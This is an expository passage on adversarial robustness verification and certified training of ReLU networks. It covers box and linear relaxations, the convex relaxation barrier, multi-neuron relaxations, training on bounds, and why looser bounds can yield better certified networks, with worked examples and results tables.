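*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how bounds start to loosen. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden ReLUs receive 2 + x and 2 − x. Both are always on, so their outputs always sum to 4, but box propagation gives the interval [3, 5] for the sum. If another ReLU receives this sum minus 3.5, its true input is always 0.5, so it is stable and needs no relaxation. However, the error from the linear calculation widens its box interval to [−0.5, 1.5], and a triangle relaxation built on that interval has a gap of 0.375.

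Xiao and colleagues also found that, in MNIST networks, box propagation overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%. An improved version, which tracks cancellations between neurons that are always on, reduced the overestimate to under 36.8% in that layer and under 0.4% in the first two.

Another way to picture the accumulation comes from Zhu and colleagues. They consider Fast-Lin, a simpler relative of CROWN that bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The relaxed neuron then obeys

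z = u/(u − l) × ẑ + δ,  with δ anywhere from 0 to −ul/(u − l).

The relaxed network is linear, and its attacker can add a separate δ at every unstable neuron as well as perturb the input, whereas a real attacker controls only the input. Every later weight matrix transmits the δ's from earlier layers and often enlarges them. This widens the intervals in later layers, which permits larger δ's there. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) bounds the total error using the vertical distance between the parallel lines in each layer, and concludes that the tightness of such methods depends heavily on the trained network's weights.

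### Why adversarial training leaves the slack in place

The adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs at the inputs PGD finds, while the bounds also depend on the weights that produce those outputs.

In the network with two linear layers, the worst change an attacker can cause depends on the product W₂W₁. Training can shrink an entry of this product by making positive and negative terms cancel. This makes the network more robust but need not reduce |W₂| |W₁|, which sets the box radius, so tightness can fall. In the earlier, more extreme example of two cancelling ReLUs with weight k, the adversarial loss is the same for every k, so minimizing it does not favor a smaller k.

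Adversarial training also does not directly penalize unstable neurons. A ReLU can switch on and off within the ball without changing the predicted class, and PGD then finds no error for training to correct. The pre-activation bounds l and u, which determine the size of the triangle, do not appear in the adversarial loss.

Adversarial training does help verification somewhat, though indirectly. Xiao and colleagues point out that in a network with a single linear layer, an ℓ∞ attacker's power is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Training against the attacker therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push many weights to zero and so makes the network easier to verify. They also saw many zero weights in adversarially trained ReLU networks.

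The indirect benefit was not enough in their experiments. They adversarially trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 that classified 99.17% of unaltered test images correctly, but a mixed-integer solver with an hour per image proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100. They then trained a similar network with an explicit penalty on the absolute weights and deleted the weights closest to zero. With a limit of two minutes per image, the solver proved robustness for 89.13% of the test images, and accuracy on unaltered images was still 98.99%. The first network's poor result probably reflects its weights more than a lack of robustness, since a network of nearly equal accuracy was much easier to verify.

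Xiao and colleagues isolated the role of unstable neurons by adding a loss term that penalises neurons whose bounds l and u have opposite signs. At one setting, the resulting network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained identically but without this term, and the solver verified it 65 times faster. Its accuracy on unaltered images was one percentage point lower.

### The best relaxation of one neuron at a time

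By 2019 researchers had published many fast verifiers based on linear relaxations, each somewhat tighter than the last. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed the best bound that any verifier of this type could reach, to test whether further refinement would eventually close the gap between verified bounds and attack results.

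Salman and colleagues first showed that the existing methods, including box propagation, Fast-Lin and CROWN, belong to one family. Each method replaces every neuron's activation function with a convex lower limit and a concave upper limit over an interval [l, u]. For a ReLU, the tightest such limits form a triangle. Wong and Kolter's fast method also belongs to the family, though it works with the dual of the linear program, a maximisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and that the dual of the exact, unrelaxed problem has this value too. No method in the family can therefore give a tighter bound than the triangle's linear program with the best available l and u.

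Finding that optimum takes a lot of computation because it requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron. The experiments involved around 100 million small jobs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table shows results from one set of experiments on the MNIST test set, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. Error rates have been converted to accuracies. The "fast relaxation" is Wong and Kolter's method, and the mixed-integer solver was limited to an hour per image.

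| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by mixed-integer solver | Certified by best relaxation | Certified by fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

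For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best relaxation certified about ten percentage points more images than the fast one, but remained 46 points below the accuracy under PGD. Some of that gap could come from adversarial examples that PGD missed, but the mixed-integer solver proved 65.63% of the images robust, so at least 27 points of the gap are due to the relaxation. For the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, the solver determined whether each image was robust, and the best relaxation came within three points of the true robust accuracy.

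The results also depend strongly on the radius. At ε = 0.03, the best relaxation certified almost 90% of the images for a network trained only against attacks. Relaxations can therefore sometimes certify such networks, at least when the network and the radius are both small.

In other experiments, Salman and colleagues estimated how large a perturbation each network could withstand. They searched for the largest radius that each relaxation could certify and the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. They tested both convolutional and fully connected networks on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The adversarial training radii were 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

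On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. For a small convolutional network with adversarial training, the average certified radius was 0.073 with the fast relaxation and only 0.086 with the best one, despite the extra computation, while PGD succeeded at 0.155 on average. The same network with ordinary training had a certified radius of only 0.019, so adversarial training improved the certificates considerably. It also improved resistance to PGD, and a wide gap remained. Networks with random weights had gaps of a similar size, which suggests that loose bounds are normal for networks and that adversarial training doesn't introduce them.

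Some of these networks differ mainly in depth, so comparing them is a rough test of whether errors compound. For adversarially trained networks with 100 ReLUs per layer, the best certified radius fell short of the PGD radius by a median of 33% with two hidden layers and 64% with nine. But in a pair of convolutional networks, the shortfall was about 36% for both, although one had twice as many convolutional layers.

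On CIFAR-10, however, the PGD radius was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius under every kind of training. In two of the four architectures, the relative gap was larger after training on the bound than after adversarial training, although the certified radius was also larger. Training on the bound can thus raise both radii without narrowing the relative gap between them. These comparisons are imprecise because they use only ten images per network and PGD gives only an upper limit on the true safe radius.

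### What the barrier covers

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They prove how tight a bound a verifier can reach if it relaxes every neuron separately over a fixed interval. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, this best bound was often far from what attacks could achieve. These results do not rule out training a network so that its relaxed bounds become accurate, and the paper cites the box-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues as a successful example.

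The theorem also does not cover exact solvers or branch and bound, nor does it cover semidefinite relaxations, which can represent interactions between neurons in a layer. Verifiers can also get around the barrier by applying a convex relaxation to several neurons jointly.

The example with two cancelling ReLUs shows how a joint relaxation can tighten the bound. Separate triangles allow the outputs z₁ and z₂ to differ, although they are always equal in the network. The smallest convex set containing every combination of x, z₁ and z₂ that the network can produce includes only points with z₁ = z₂. A relaxation that uses this set gives a margin of exactly 1 and certifies the network for every k.

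Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, analyse how far this approach can go. An early method, k-ReLU, groups up to k unstable neurons from a layer. That does not help when the lost information concerns a stable neuron. For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The result cannot exceed 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the ReLU receives zero, but the triangle relaxation allows it to output 0.5, so the upper bound is 1.5. This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and also returns 1.5. A stronger relaxation also relates the ReLU's output to x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, so the sum is at most 1 and the bound is exact.

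Joint relaxations take more computation to solve, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a practical verifier can use only some of them.

Even unlimited computation would not make joint relaxations exact for every network. Mao and colleagues prove this first for the strongest relaxation that considers all the neurons in a layer together but treats one layer at a time. In their example, two hidden neurons can produce the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the outputs u₁ and u₂. Its true minimum is 1, but it equals 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily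 large.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues show that if a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, its bounds are loose on some network. They prove this by inserting extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two critical parts of the network are too far apart for the relaxation to consider them together. This is a worst-case result, so it does not predict how loose joint relaxations are on networks that people actually train.

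Joint relaxations can be exact when combined with branch and bound. Mao and colleagues compare the strongest layerwise relaxation with single-neuron relaxations by counting the subproblems each requires under the worst-case order of splits. The joint relaxation never requires more, and in one construction it requires exponentially fewer than DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. This is because a joint relaxation can be exact while some neurons are still unstable, whereas the single-neuron procedure in their comparison continues until every neuron is stable. However, each subproblem takes more computation with the joint relaxation, so the proof may not be faster.

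## Training a network on its own bound

Salman and colleagues' barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a network whose weights are already fixed. Certified training changes the weights, using gradient descent to move towards networks for which the bound is good. The case for doing this rests on five premises:

1. Minimising any upper bound on the worst-case loss limits that loss, however loose the bound is.
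2. The bound is differentiable in the weights, so gradient descent can lower it.
3. The looseness also depends on the weights, so descent can remove it.
4. Accurate networks with tight bounds exist.
5. The optimiser finds them.

People often add a stronger claim, that relaxation bounds are meaningful only for networks trained on them.

### What the premises require

Any upper bound on the worst-case loss can serve as a training objective. If training brings the bound down to 0.5, the worst-case loss is at most 0.5, even if the bound is loose. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, contrast this with adversarial training, which minimises a lower bound. In adversarial training, weights that happen to defeat the attack get a misleadingly low loss, which can steer the optimiser towards them. Minimising an upper bound tends to steer it away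 from weights that make the bound loose, because their loss is misleadingly high.

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, there is a value below which the guarantee takes hold. If mⱼ is the provable lower bound on the margin over rival j, the loss for one image is

ln(1 + sum over rivals j of exp(−mⱼ)).

When this is below ln 2, about 0.69, the sum is below 1, so every mⱼ is positive and the image is certified. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so the premise is useful only if descent brings the loss well below that value. The premise also covers only the training images, so each test image needs its own certificate.

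The software that computes gradients for ordinary training can also differentiate box propagation, which consists of matrix products, absolute values and clipping at zero. The derivative is undefined at a few points, such as a weight of exactly zero, but ordinary training of ReLU networks has the same problem where a ReLU's input is zero.

Gradient descent can tighten a loose bound, as the earlier network with margin 1 + k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x) shows. Its box bound is 1 − k, so the loss on that bound is ln(1 + exp(k − 1)), which rises with k. Starting from k = 3, three gradient steps of size 1 take k to 2.12, 1.37 and 0.78, and the box bound rises from −2 to 0.22. The network computes the same function throughout, but box propagation can now certify it.

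The provable margin is the true minimum margin minus the slack in the bound, and both depend on the weights. So training on the bound can make the network more robust, make the bound tighter, or both.

None of this guarantees that accurate networks with tight bounds exist. A constant network has exact box bounds but is useless, and exact bounds severely restrict the weights. Even if a good network exists, gradient descent may not find it, because the loss is not convex, and Mao and colleagues cite evidence that tighter relaxations often make optimisation harder.

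The claim about "only" does not follow from the five premises, since all five could hold while a stronger verifier certified many networks that nobody trained for it. Researchers also differ in how strongly they state the claim. Wong and Kolter write that their bounds are by far the tightest and most useful on networks trained to minimise them, which leaves room for some use elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues go further and say that a relaxation-based certificate works well only on models trained for that certificate. An adversarially trained MNIST network is already an exception, though a small one at a small radius: Salman and colleagues' best relaxation certified almost 90% of the images for it at ε = 0.03.

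### From bound to loss

Training on box bounds changes only a few steps of ordinary training. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Place a box of radius ε around each image and propagate it to the last hidden layer.
2. Fold the margin over each rival class into the last layer and compute its lower bound mⱼ.
3. Feed the cross-entropy function a score of 0 for the correct class and −mⱼ for each rival.
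4. Compute the gradient of this loss and update the weights.

The radius starts at or near zero and rises to its target as training proceeds.

Wong and Kolter prove that this kind of substitution gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that the loss depends only on differences between scores and never rises when a margin grows. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. The substitution itself adds some slack, because the worst input for one rival class may not be the worst for another. Suppose that with three classes an attacker can reduce either margin to 1, but only at inputs where the other margin is 3. The true worst-case loss is then ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³), about 0.35. The training loss uses 1 for both margins and comes to about 0.55, even though each margin bound is exact.

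Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues published the best-known form of the method in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, a later version of their 2018 paper on interval bound propagation. Their loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and the loss computed from the box bound. The ordinary loss starts with all the weight and, on most of their datasets, ends with half, which improved accuracy on unaltered images. They also found that the training radius need not equal the test radius; their best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

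Training must increase ε gradually. The 2018 tutorial reports that a network trained at ε = 0.1 from the start ends up assigning equal probability to every digit, and Gowal and colleagues also found the gradual increase necessary. The box rules may explain why. Let a unit in the last hidden layer have the output interval [l, u], and let d be its weight towards the correct class minus its weight towards a rival. The unit contributes d·l to the bound on the margin if d is positive and d·u if d is negative, so the bound uses the lowest possible output of a helpful unit and the highest possible output of a harmful one.

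In an untrained network the boxes are very wide. Wong and Kolter drew random weights for a network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and found one output that could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. Propagating a range for each neuron separately gave −11.68 to 13.47. With boxes this wide, almost every ReLU in the last hidden layer could be off somewhere in the box, so l = 0. A positive d then adds nothing to the bound, while a negative d lowers it. A weight that favours one digit lowers the bound on images of the other digits, so if every interval starts at zero, the last layer can do no better than give all the digits equal weights. The predictions then depend only on the biases, and because the ten digits are about equally common, the best biases give them nearly equal probabilities.

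Training cannot then recover, because the gradient reaches the earlier layers only through the differences between the last layer's weights. These differences are now zero, so the earlier layers cannot learn to produce narrower intervals. Starting with a small ε avoids this, because many units then have l above zero and the last layer can use them. Each later increase in ε starts from a network that already separates the digits.

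Training can start at a larger radius when the bound is tighter. Wong and Kolter found that training at ε = 0.1 from the start got stuck for some random initial weights but not for others. The runs that got stuck all succeeded when training instead started at 0.05 and the radius increased evenly over the first ten passes through the data.

### The same digits, two kinds of training

*From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports results for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, one trained on its box bound and the other trained with PGD. The first network's true error under the worst permitted changes is between 7.79%, its error under PGD, and 9.67%, its certified error (the share of test images that box bounds fail to certify). For the PGD-trained network, the same methods give a range of 2.8% to 100%.

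The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the two architectures differ slightly. Both networks have four convolutional layers, a layer of 100 units and the same number of weights. Both halve the image's width and height twice, but the PGD-trained network does so in its second and fourth layers, and the bound-trained network in its first and fourth. The bound-trained network therefore has about 28,000 ReLUs, compared with 47,000 in the PGD-trained network.

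This difference seems to matter little, because the bound-trained network was also uncertifiable at first. The training radius was at most 0.01 for the first five passes through the data, and after each one the certified error at ε = 0.1 was 100%. By the end of those passes, the network misclassified only about 2% of unaltered images. When the training radius jumped to 0.05, the error on unaltered images rose to 16.2%, but the certified error fell to 82.9%. Four more passes at that radius reduced the certified error to 16.9%, and fifteen at 0.1 reduced it to 9.67%. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the weights.

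The bound-trained network misclassifies 5.15% of the unaltered images, while the PGD-trained network misclassifies only 0.85% and also does better under the attack. The tutorial describes its radius schedule as chosen "rather randomly" and notes that tuning would improve the bound-trained network considerably.

### The dual of the linear program as a second network

Wong and Kolter train on a tighter bound than the box gives. Solving their linear program for every image at every training step would be too slow, so they use a feasible, not necessarily optimal, solution to its dual, which still gives a valid bound.

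They discovered that a candidate solution can be computed by something very like backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. The calculation starts at the margin with the value −1 and moves back through the layers, multiplying by the transpose of each weight matrix. At each ReLU it changes the incoming value ν̂ to

ν = 0 if the neuron is always off,
ν = ν̂ if it is always on,
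ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l) if it is unstable.

For unstable neurons the dual problem allows a choice of slope when ν̂ is negative. Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear. This corresponds to the parallel lines of Fast-Lin. If ν̂₁ is the vector that arrives at the input x₀, the bound on the margin is

The bound is −(sum over layers of ν · b) − x₀ · ν̂₁ − ε(sum of the absolute entries of ν̂₁) + sum over unstable neurons of l · max(0, ν).

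The term with ε is the most an attacker can gain by changing the input. The last term is the effect of the relaxation on the bound. It is never positive, because l is negative for an unstable neuron.

In the toy network with margin 5 − p − q, both neurons have l = −4 and u = 4. The pass starts with −1 at the margin. Multiplying by the last layer's weights of −1 gives 1 at each neuron, and the factor u/(u − l) reduces this to 1/2. The two neurons' contributions cancel at the inputs, so ν̂₁ is zero. The bias contributes 5 and each unstable neuron contributes −4 × 1/2 = −2, so the bound is 5 − 4 = 1, which is the exact minimum.

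The intervals [l, u] come from the same calculation, applied to each neuron in turn instead of to the margin. This step takes the most computation because it requires one pass for each input dimension and further passes for the unstable neurons. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Locus Lab applies the method to its twelve points in the plane. After ordinary training, the linear program had certified eight of them. When a network of the same architecture was trained on the dual bound instead, that bound certified all twelve after about 3,500 steps. The dual bound is looser than the linear program, so the training more than made up for the weaker verifier. Much of the gain was real robustness, because the decision boundary no longer runs through any of the squares around the points.

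Wong and Kolter also tested the method on real data. In the table, HAR is a dataset for recognising human activities, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
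| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For the networks trained on the bound, the certified error is between 0.4 and 7 percentage points above the error under PGD, so neither figure can be far from the true robust error. The rows for ordinary training are weaker evidence about how loose the bound is, because those networks fail on most inputs under attack. No verifier could have certified more than about a third of the inputs in any of the four rows. Adversarially trained networks, which the table doesn't include, would make a fairer comparison.

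### A semidefinite bound, and a test with the verifiers exchanged

Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different trainable certificate at almost the same time, for networks with one hidden layer. Let f be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct one, so an attacker wants f to be positive. Changing each pixel by up to ε can raise f by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) that f's gradient has anywhere in the ball. That gradient depends on the input only through which ReLUs are on. They drop the requirement that a real input produce the on/off pattern, and let each ReLU's switch take any value from 0 (off) to 1 (on).

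The remaining problem, maximising a quadratic function over a box, is still hard in general. It resembles MAXCUT, a problem about dividing a graph in two, which has a good semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation replaces the products of pairs of variables with the entries of a matrix, and requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues) and have no diagonal entry above 1. The resulting limit on the attacker's gain depends on the weights but not on the image, so one number per pair of classes covers the whole dataset.

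During training, Raghunathan and colleagues add these numbers to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Solving a semidefinite program at each step would be too slow, so they too use the dual, where the main computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so the optimiser can update them along with the weights, and a certificate is available at every stage of training.

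The MNIST network trained in this way had 500 hidden units and a certified error of 35% at ε = 0.1. The same architecture trained with PGD had a lower error under attack, 11% compared with about 15%, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far above 11%. Training with either of two generic penalties on the size of the weights didn't help either, because PGD raised the error of those networks above 35%, the certified limit for any attack on the first network.

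Wong and Kolter then supplied a network of the same architecture, trained on their linear bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues tested both certificates on both networks.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

When a network is checked with a bound it was not trained on, almost all the failures to certify are due to the looseness of that bound. On the network trained with the linear bound, that bound proves that at least 74% of the images are safe, but the semidefinite bound certifies only 7%. On the network trained with the semidefinite bound, that bound certifies 65% and the linear bound 1%. Training on a bound therefore fitted each network to one verifier without making it easy to verify in general.

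This is some of the best early evidence for the claim that bounds are meaningful only for networks trained on them, but it covers just two fast bounds from 2017 and 2018 on one small architecture. Locus Lab notes that a later semidefinite verifier gave tighter bounds and depended less on how a network was trained, although it was too slow to use during training. Exact solvers could also verify some networks trained with heuristic defences.

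### Training on the loosest bound

If gradient descent can tighten a loose bound, even the box might be good enough. Gowal and colleagues tested this and found that networks adapt well to the box. They trained a small network on thirteen points in the plane and drew the region of outputs that an attacker could reach, along with the box around it. The box was far larger than the region at the start, visibly tighter after 200 steps, and tighter still after 800.

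For larger networks, the box bound certified nearly everything at large radii that an exact solver could certify in ten minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the box bound gave a certified error of 8.21% and the solver 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was larger at a small radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the box bound gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%.

The solver did much worse on networks trained with PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best PGD-trained network had an error of 1.34% under attack, lower than the best box-trained network's. Within the same time limit, however, the solver certified nearly 98% of the images for the box-trained network and none for the PGD-trained one. Solvers are much faster now, so this result only shows what was practical in 2018 and 2019.

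Box training is also fast. One pass through MNIST with a small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 the certified error was 93.87%, below the 99.9% of a constant classifier, but the network misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered images, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

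### What happens to the weights

Training on a bound tends to leave few unstable neurons, even when the loss has no term for them. One reason is that, under the box rule for the last layer, a unit that helps to identify a digit raises the bound only to the extent that it is certain to be on for images of that digit, and it lowers the bound for images of other digits unless it is certain to be off for them. Wong and Kolter found this pattern in their MNIST network, trained on the linear bound. For a typical image, more than half of the ReLUs in the first hidden layer were always off. In the third, about 90% were always off and very few were unstable. The dual bound for this network was also very close to the optimum of the linear program, much closer than for networks with random weights or ordinary training.

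Training on a bound shrinks many weights to zero. When Wong and Kolter plotted a random selection of the network's convolutional filters, most of the entries were zero, and some filters were zero throughout. The arithmetic of boxes shows why, since each absolute weight multiplies the width of the interval it passes on. A loss that rises with the width therefore penalises absolute weights, most heavily where the incoming intervals are wide, and a weight stays nonzero only if its contribution to the margin outweighs the penalty for the extra width.

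Under Mao and colleagues' condition, box bounds are exact only if all the paths from an input to an output contribute with the same sign, which smaller weights alone do not ensure. A two-layer linear network with no zero weights cannot satisfy this condition and output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because exactly one of the four effects of the two inputs on the two outputs is negative, and the condition requires an even number. A network with zero weights can do both if one hidden unit carries x₁ and another carries x₂, since each output then depends on each input through a single path and nothing can cancel.

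In practice, box training brings networks close to this condition. Mao and colleagues' box-trained CIFAR-10 networks had a tightness of 0.8 or more, where 1 means exact bounds. They found that training without box bounds barely increases tightness. They think the restriction on the weights helps explain why box-trained networks lose accuracy. They also found that high tightness isn't generally necessary for robustness, and that methods that raise it less can perform better.

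### Training for an exact solver

The bound need not be the main training loss. Xiao and colleagues added their penalty on unstable neurons to adversarial training, to make the networks easier for an exact solver to verify. The product of the signs of l and u would measure stability directly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they used a smooth substitute for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l).

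The penalty is close to −1 when u·l is large and positive, and close to 1 when u·l is large and negative. Interval arithmetic gives the bounds l and u. It may classify a stable neuron as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron.

Training on a bound can make a network more robust and also make its robustness easier to prove, and this method separates the two effects. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 95.12% without the penalty and 95.13% with it, while certified accuracy, with a limit of two minutes per image, rose from 91.58% to 94.33%. Since accuracy under attack barely changed, the gain most likely came from faster proofs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, while certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the solver finishing more often within the time limit.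 Accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points, to 40.45%.

Neither the PGD loss nor the penalty is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness. Every guarantee comes from running the solver after training. Verification also gets harder as networks grow. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network trained with the same penalty did slightly better under attack than the smaller one, but its certified accuracy was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network.

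### Penalising the gap itself

A relaxation can be exact even when some neurons are unstable, so a tight bound does not require removing them all. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalise the looseness directly. They train on a linear bound like Wong and Kolter's, which identifies the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. They run this input through the real network and compare the real margin with the relaxed one. The difference is an upper limit on the looseness, so the bound is exact when the difference is zero, and training can reduce it otherwise.

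Zhu and colleagues add the penalty to the loss computed from the bound, because the penalty alone could close the gap between the real and relaxed margins while both fall. The loss pushes the relaxed margin up. They found that a second penalty, which compares the relaxed and real values neuron by neuron, worked better. The final margins can be close even when the relaxed activations are impossible for a ReLU network, for example when some are negative. In all their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalties gave higher certified accuracy than training on the bound alone.

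Training a network on its own bound has since spread beyond robustness. Engineers sometimes replace a complicated function with a small neural network, called a surrogate model, and then search for the input that minimises its output. The search uses the same mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs as exact verification, so loose bounds and unstable neurons also slow it down. Unlike robustness verification, this problem has no attacker or correct class, and the bounds must hold over the whole range of possible inputs rather than a small ball around each image.

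*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) tests three penalties for this purpose. The first is the average width u − l over all hidden neurons. The second is each unstable neuron's distance from stability, the smaller of |l| and u. The third fixes the input at a training point and measures how far the lowest output the linear program permits falls below the network's actual output. This third penalty requires solving the linear program during training, and the solver's dual variables supply the gradient.

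On standard test functions with two inputs, the penalties cut the solver's time by up to four orders of magnitude. Without them, searches over the deepest networks, which had five hidden layers of 25 neurons, consistently exceeded the 30-minute limit. A moderate penalty on the widths roughly halved the number of unstable neurons on two of the three functions. In networks with three hidden layers, 32 to 43 of the 75 neurons remained unstable, and most searches on these two functions then took less than a second.

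With the weakest width penalty, the networks' average test error was 0.40 to 0.78 times that of unpenalised networks, depending on depth. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it was 3 to 11 times that of unpenalised networks. The linear-program penalty made training roughly five to ten times slower, but Tsay argues that the extra time is worthwhile when many later searches use the same network.

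## Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with the crudest bound, the box, often gives the highest certified accuracy. If gradient descent always found the best weights, training on a provably tighter bound would do at least as well. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations to find out why the box often does better. This question bears on the fifth premise behind certified training, that the optimiser finds accurate networks with tight bounds.

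Three of the five relaxations are the box, CROWN and Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin uses the same parallel lines as Wong and Kolter's training. The fourth, the hybrid box, tracks linear formulas through the network as CROWN does, but replaces the output of each unstable ReLU with an interval. The fifth, here called CROWN on box intervals, takes every neuron's l and u from box propagation and uses CROWN only for the final margin.

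Jovanović and colleagues ranked the five relaxations by tightness, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for one ordinarily trained MNIST network. They then trained networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The dense networks have five fully connected layers, and the others are small convolutional networks.

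| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN on box intervals | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
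| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The box has the best result in five of the six columns, but its lead on the dense MNIST network depends on the random seed and learning rate. Its 74.0% on that network is the best of ten seeds. The average is 70.7%, about level with the single run of CROWN on box intervals. With the learning rate doubled, the box fell to 61.1%, while CROWN on box intervals reached 70.3%. On the convolutional MNIST network, the box stayed at least eight points ahead of CROWN, CROWN on box intervals and Fast-Lin under every initialisation, optimiser and learning rate tried.

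The advantage of looser bounds mostly disappears at small radii. On the dense MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Fast-Lin reached 92.5%, CROWN 91.6% and the box 89.5%.

Being tighter on an ordinary network also doesn't guarantee that a relaxation can reach higher certified accuracy through training. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is tighter than another for every choice of weights, its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high, because the best weights for the looser relaxation give at least the same certified accuracy under the tighter one. Of the four alternatives, only the hybrid box is provably tighter than the box in this sense. CROWN can be much looser than the box on a box-trained network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network on its box bounds and found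 that at ε = 0.3 the box certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN 34.74%. CROWN's poor training results are therefore consistent with the theorem. The hybrid box's results are harder to explain, because it certifies everything that the box certifies and still produces worse networks.

### A bound that jumps

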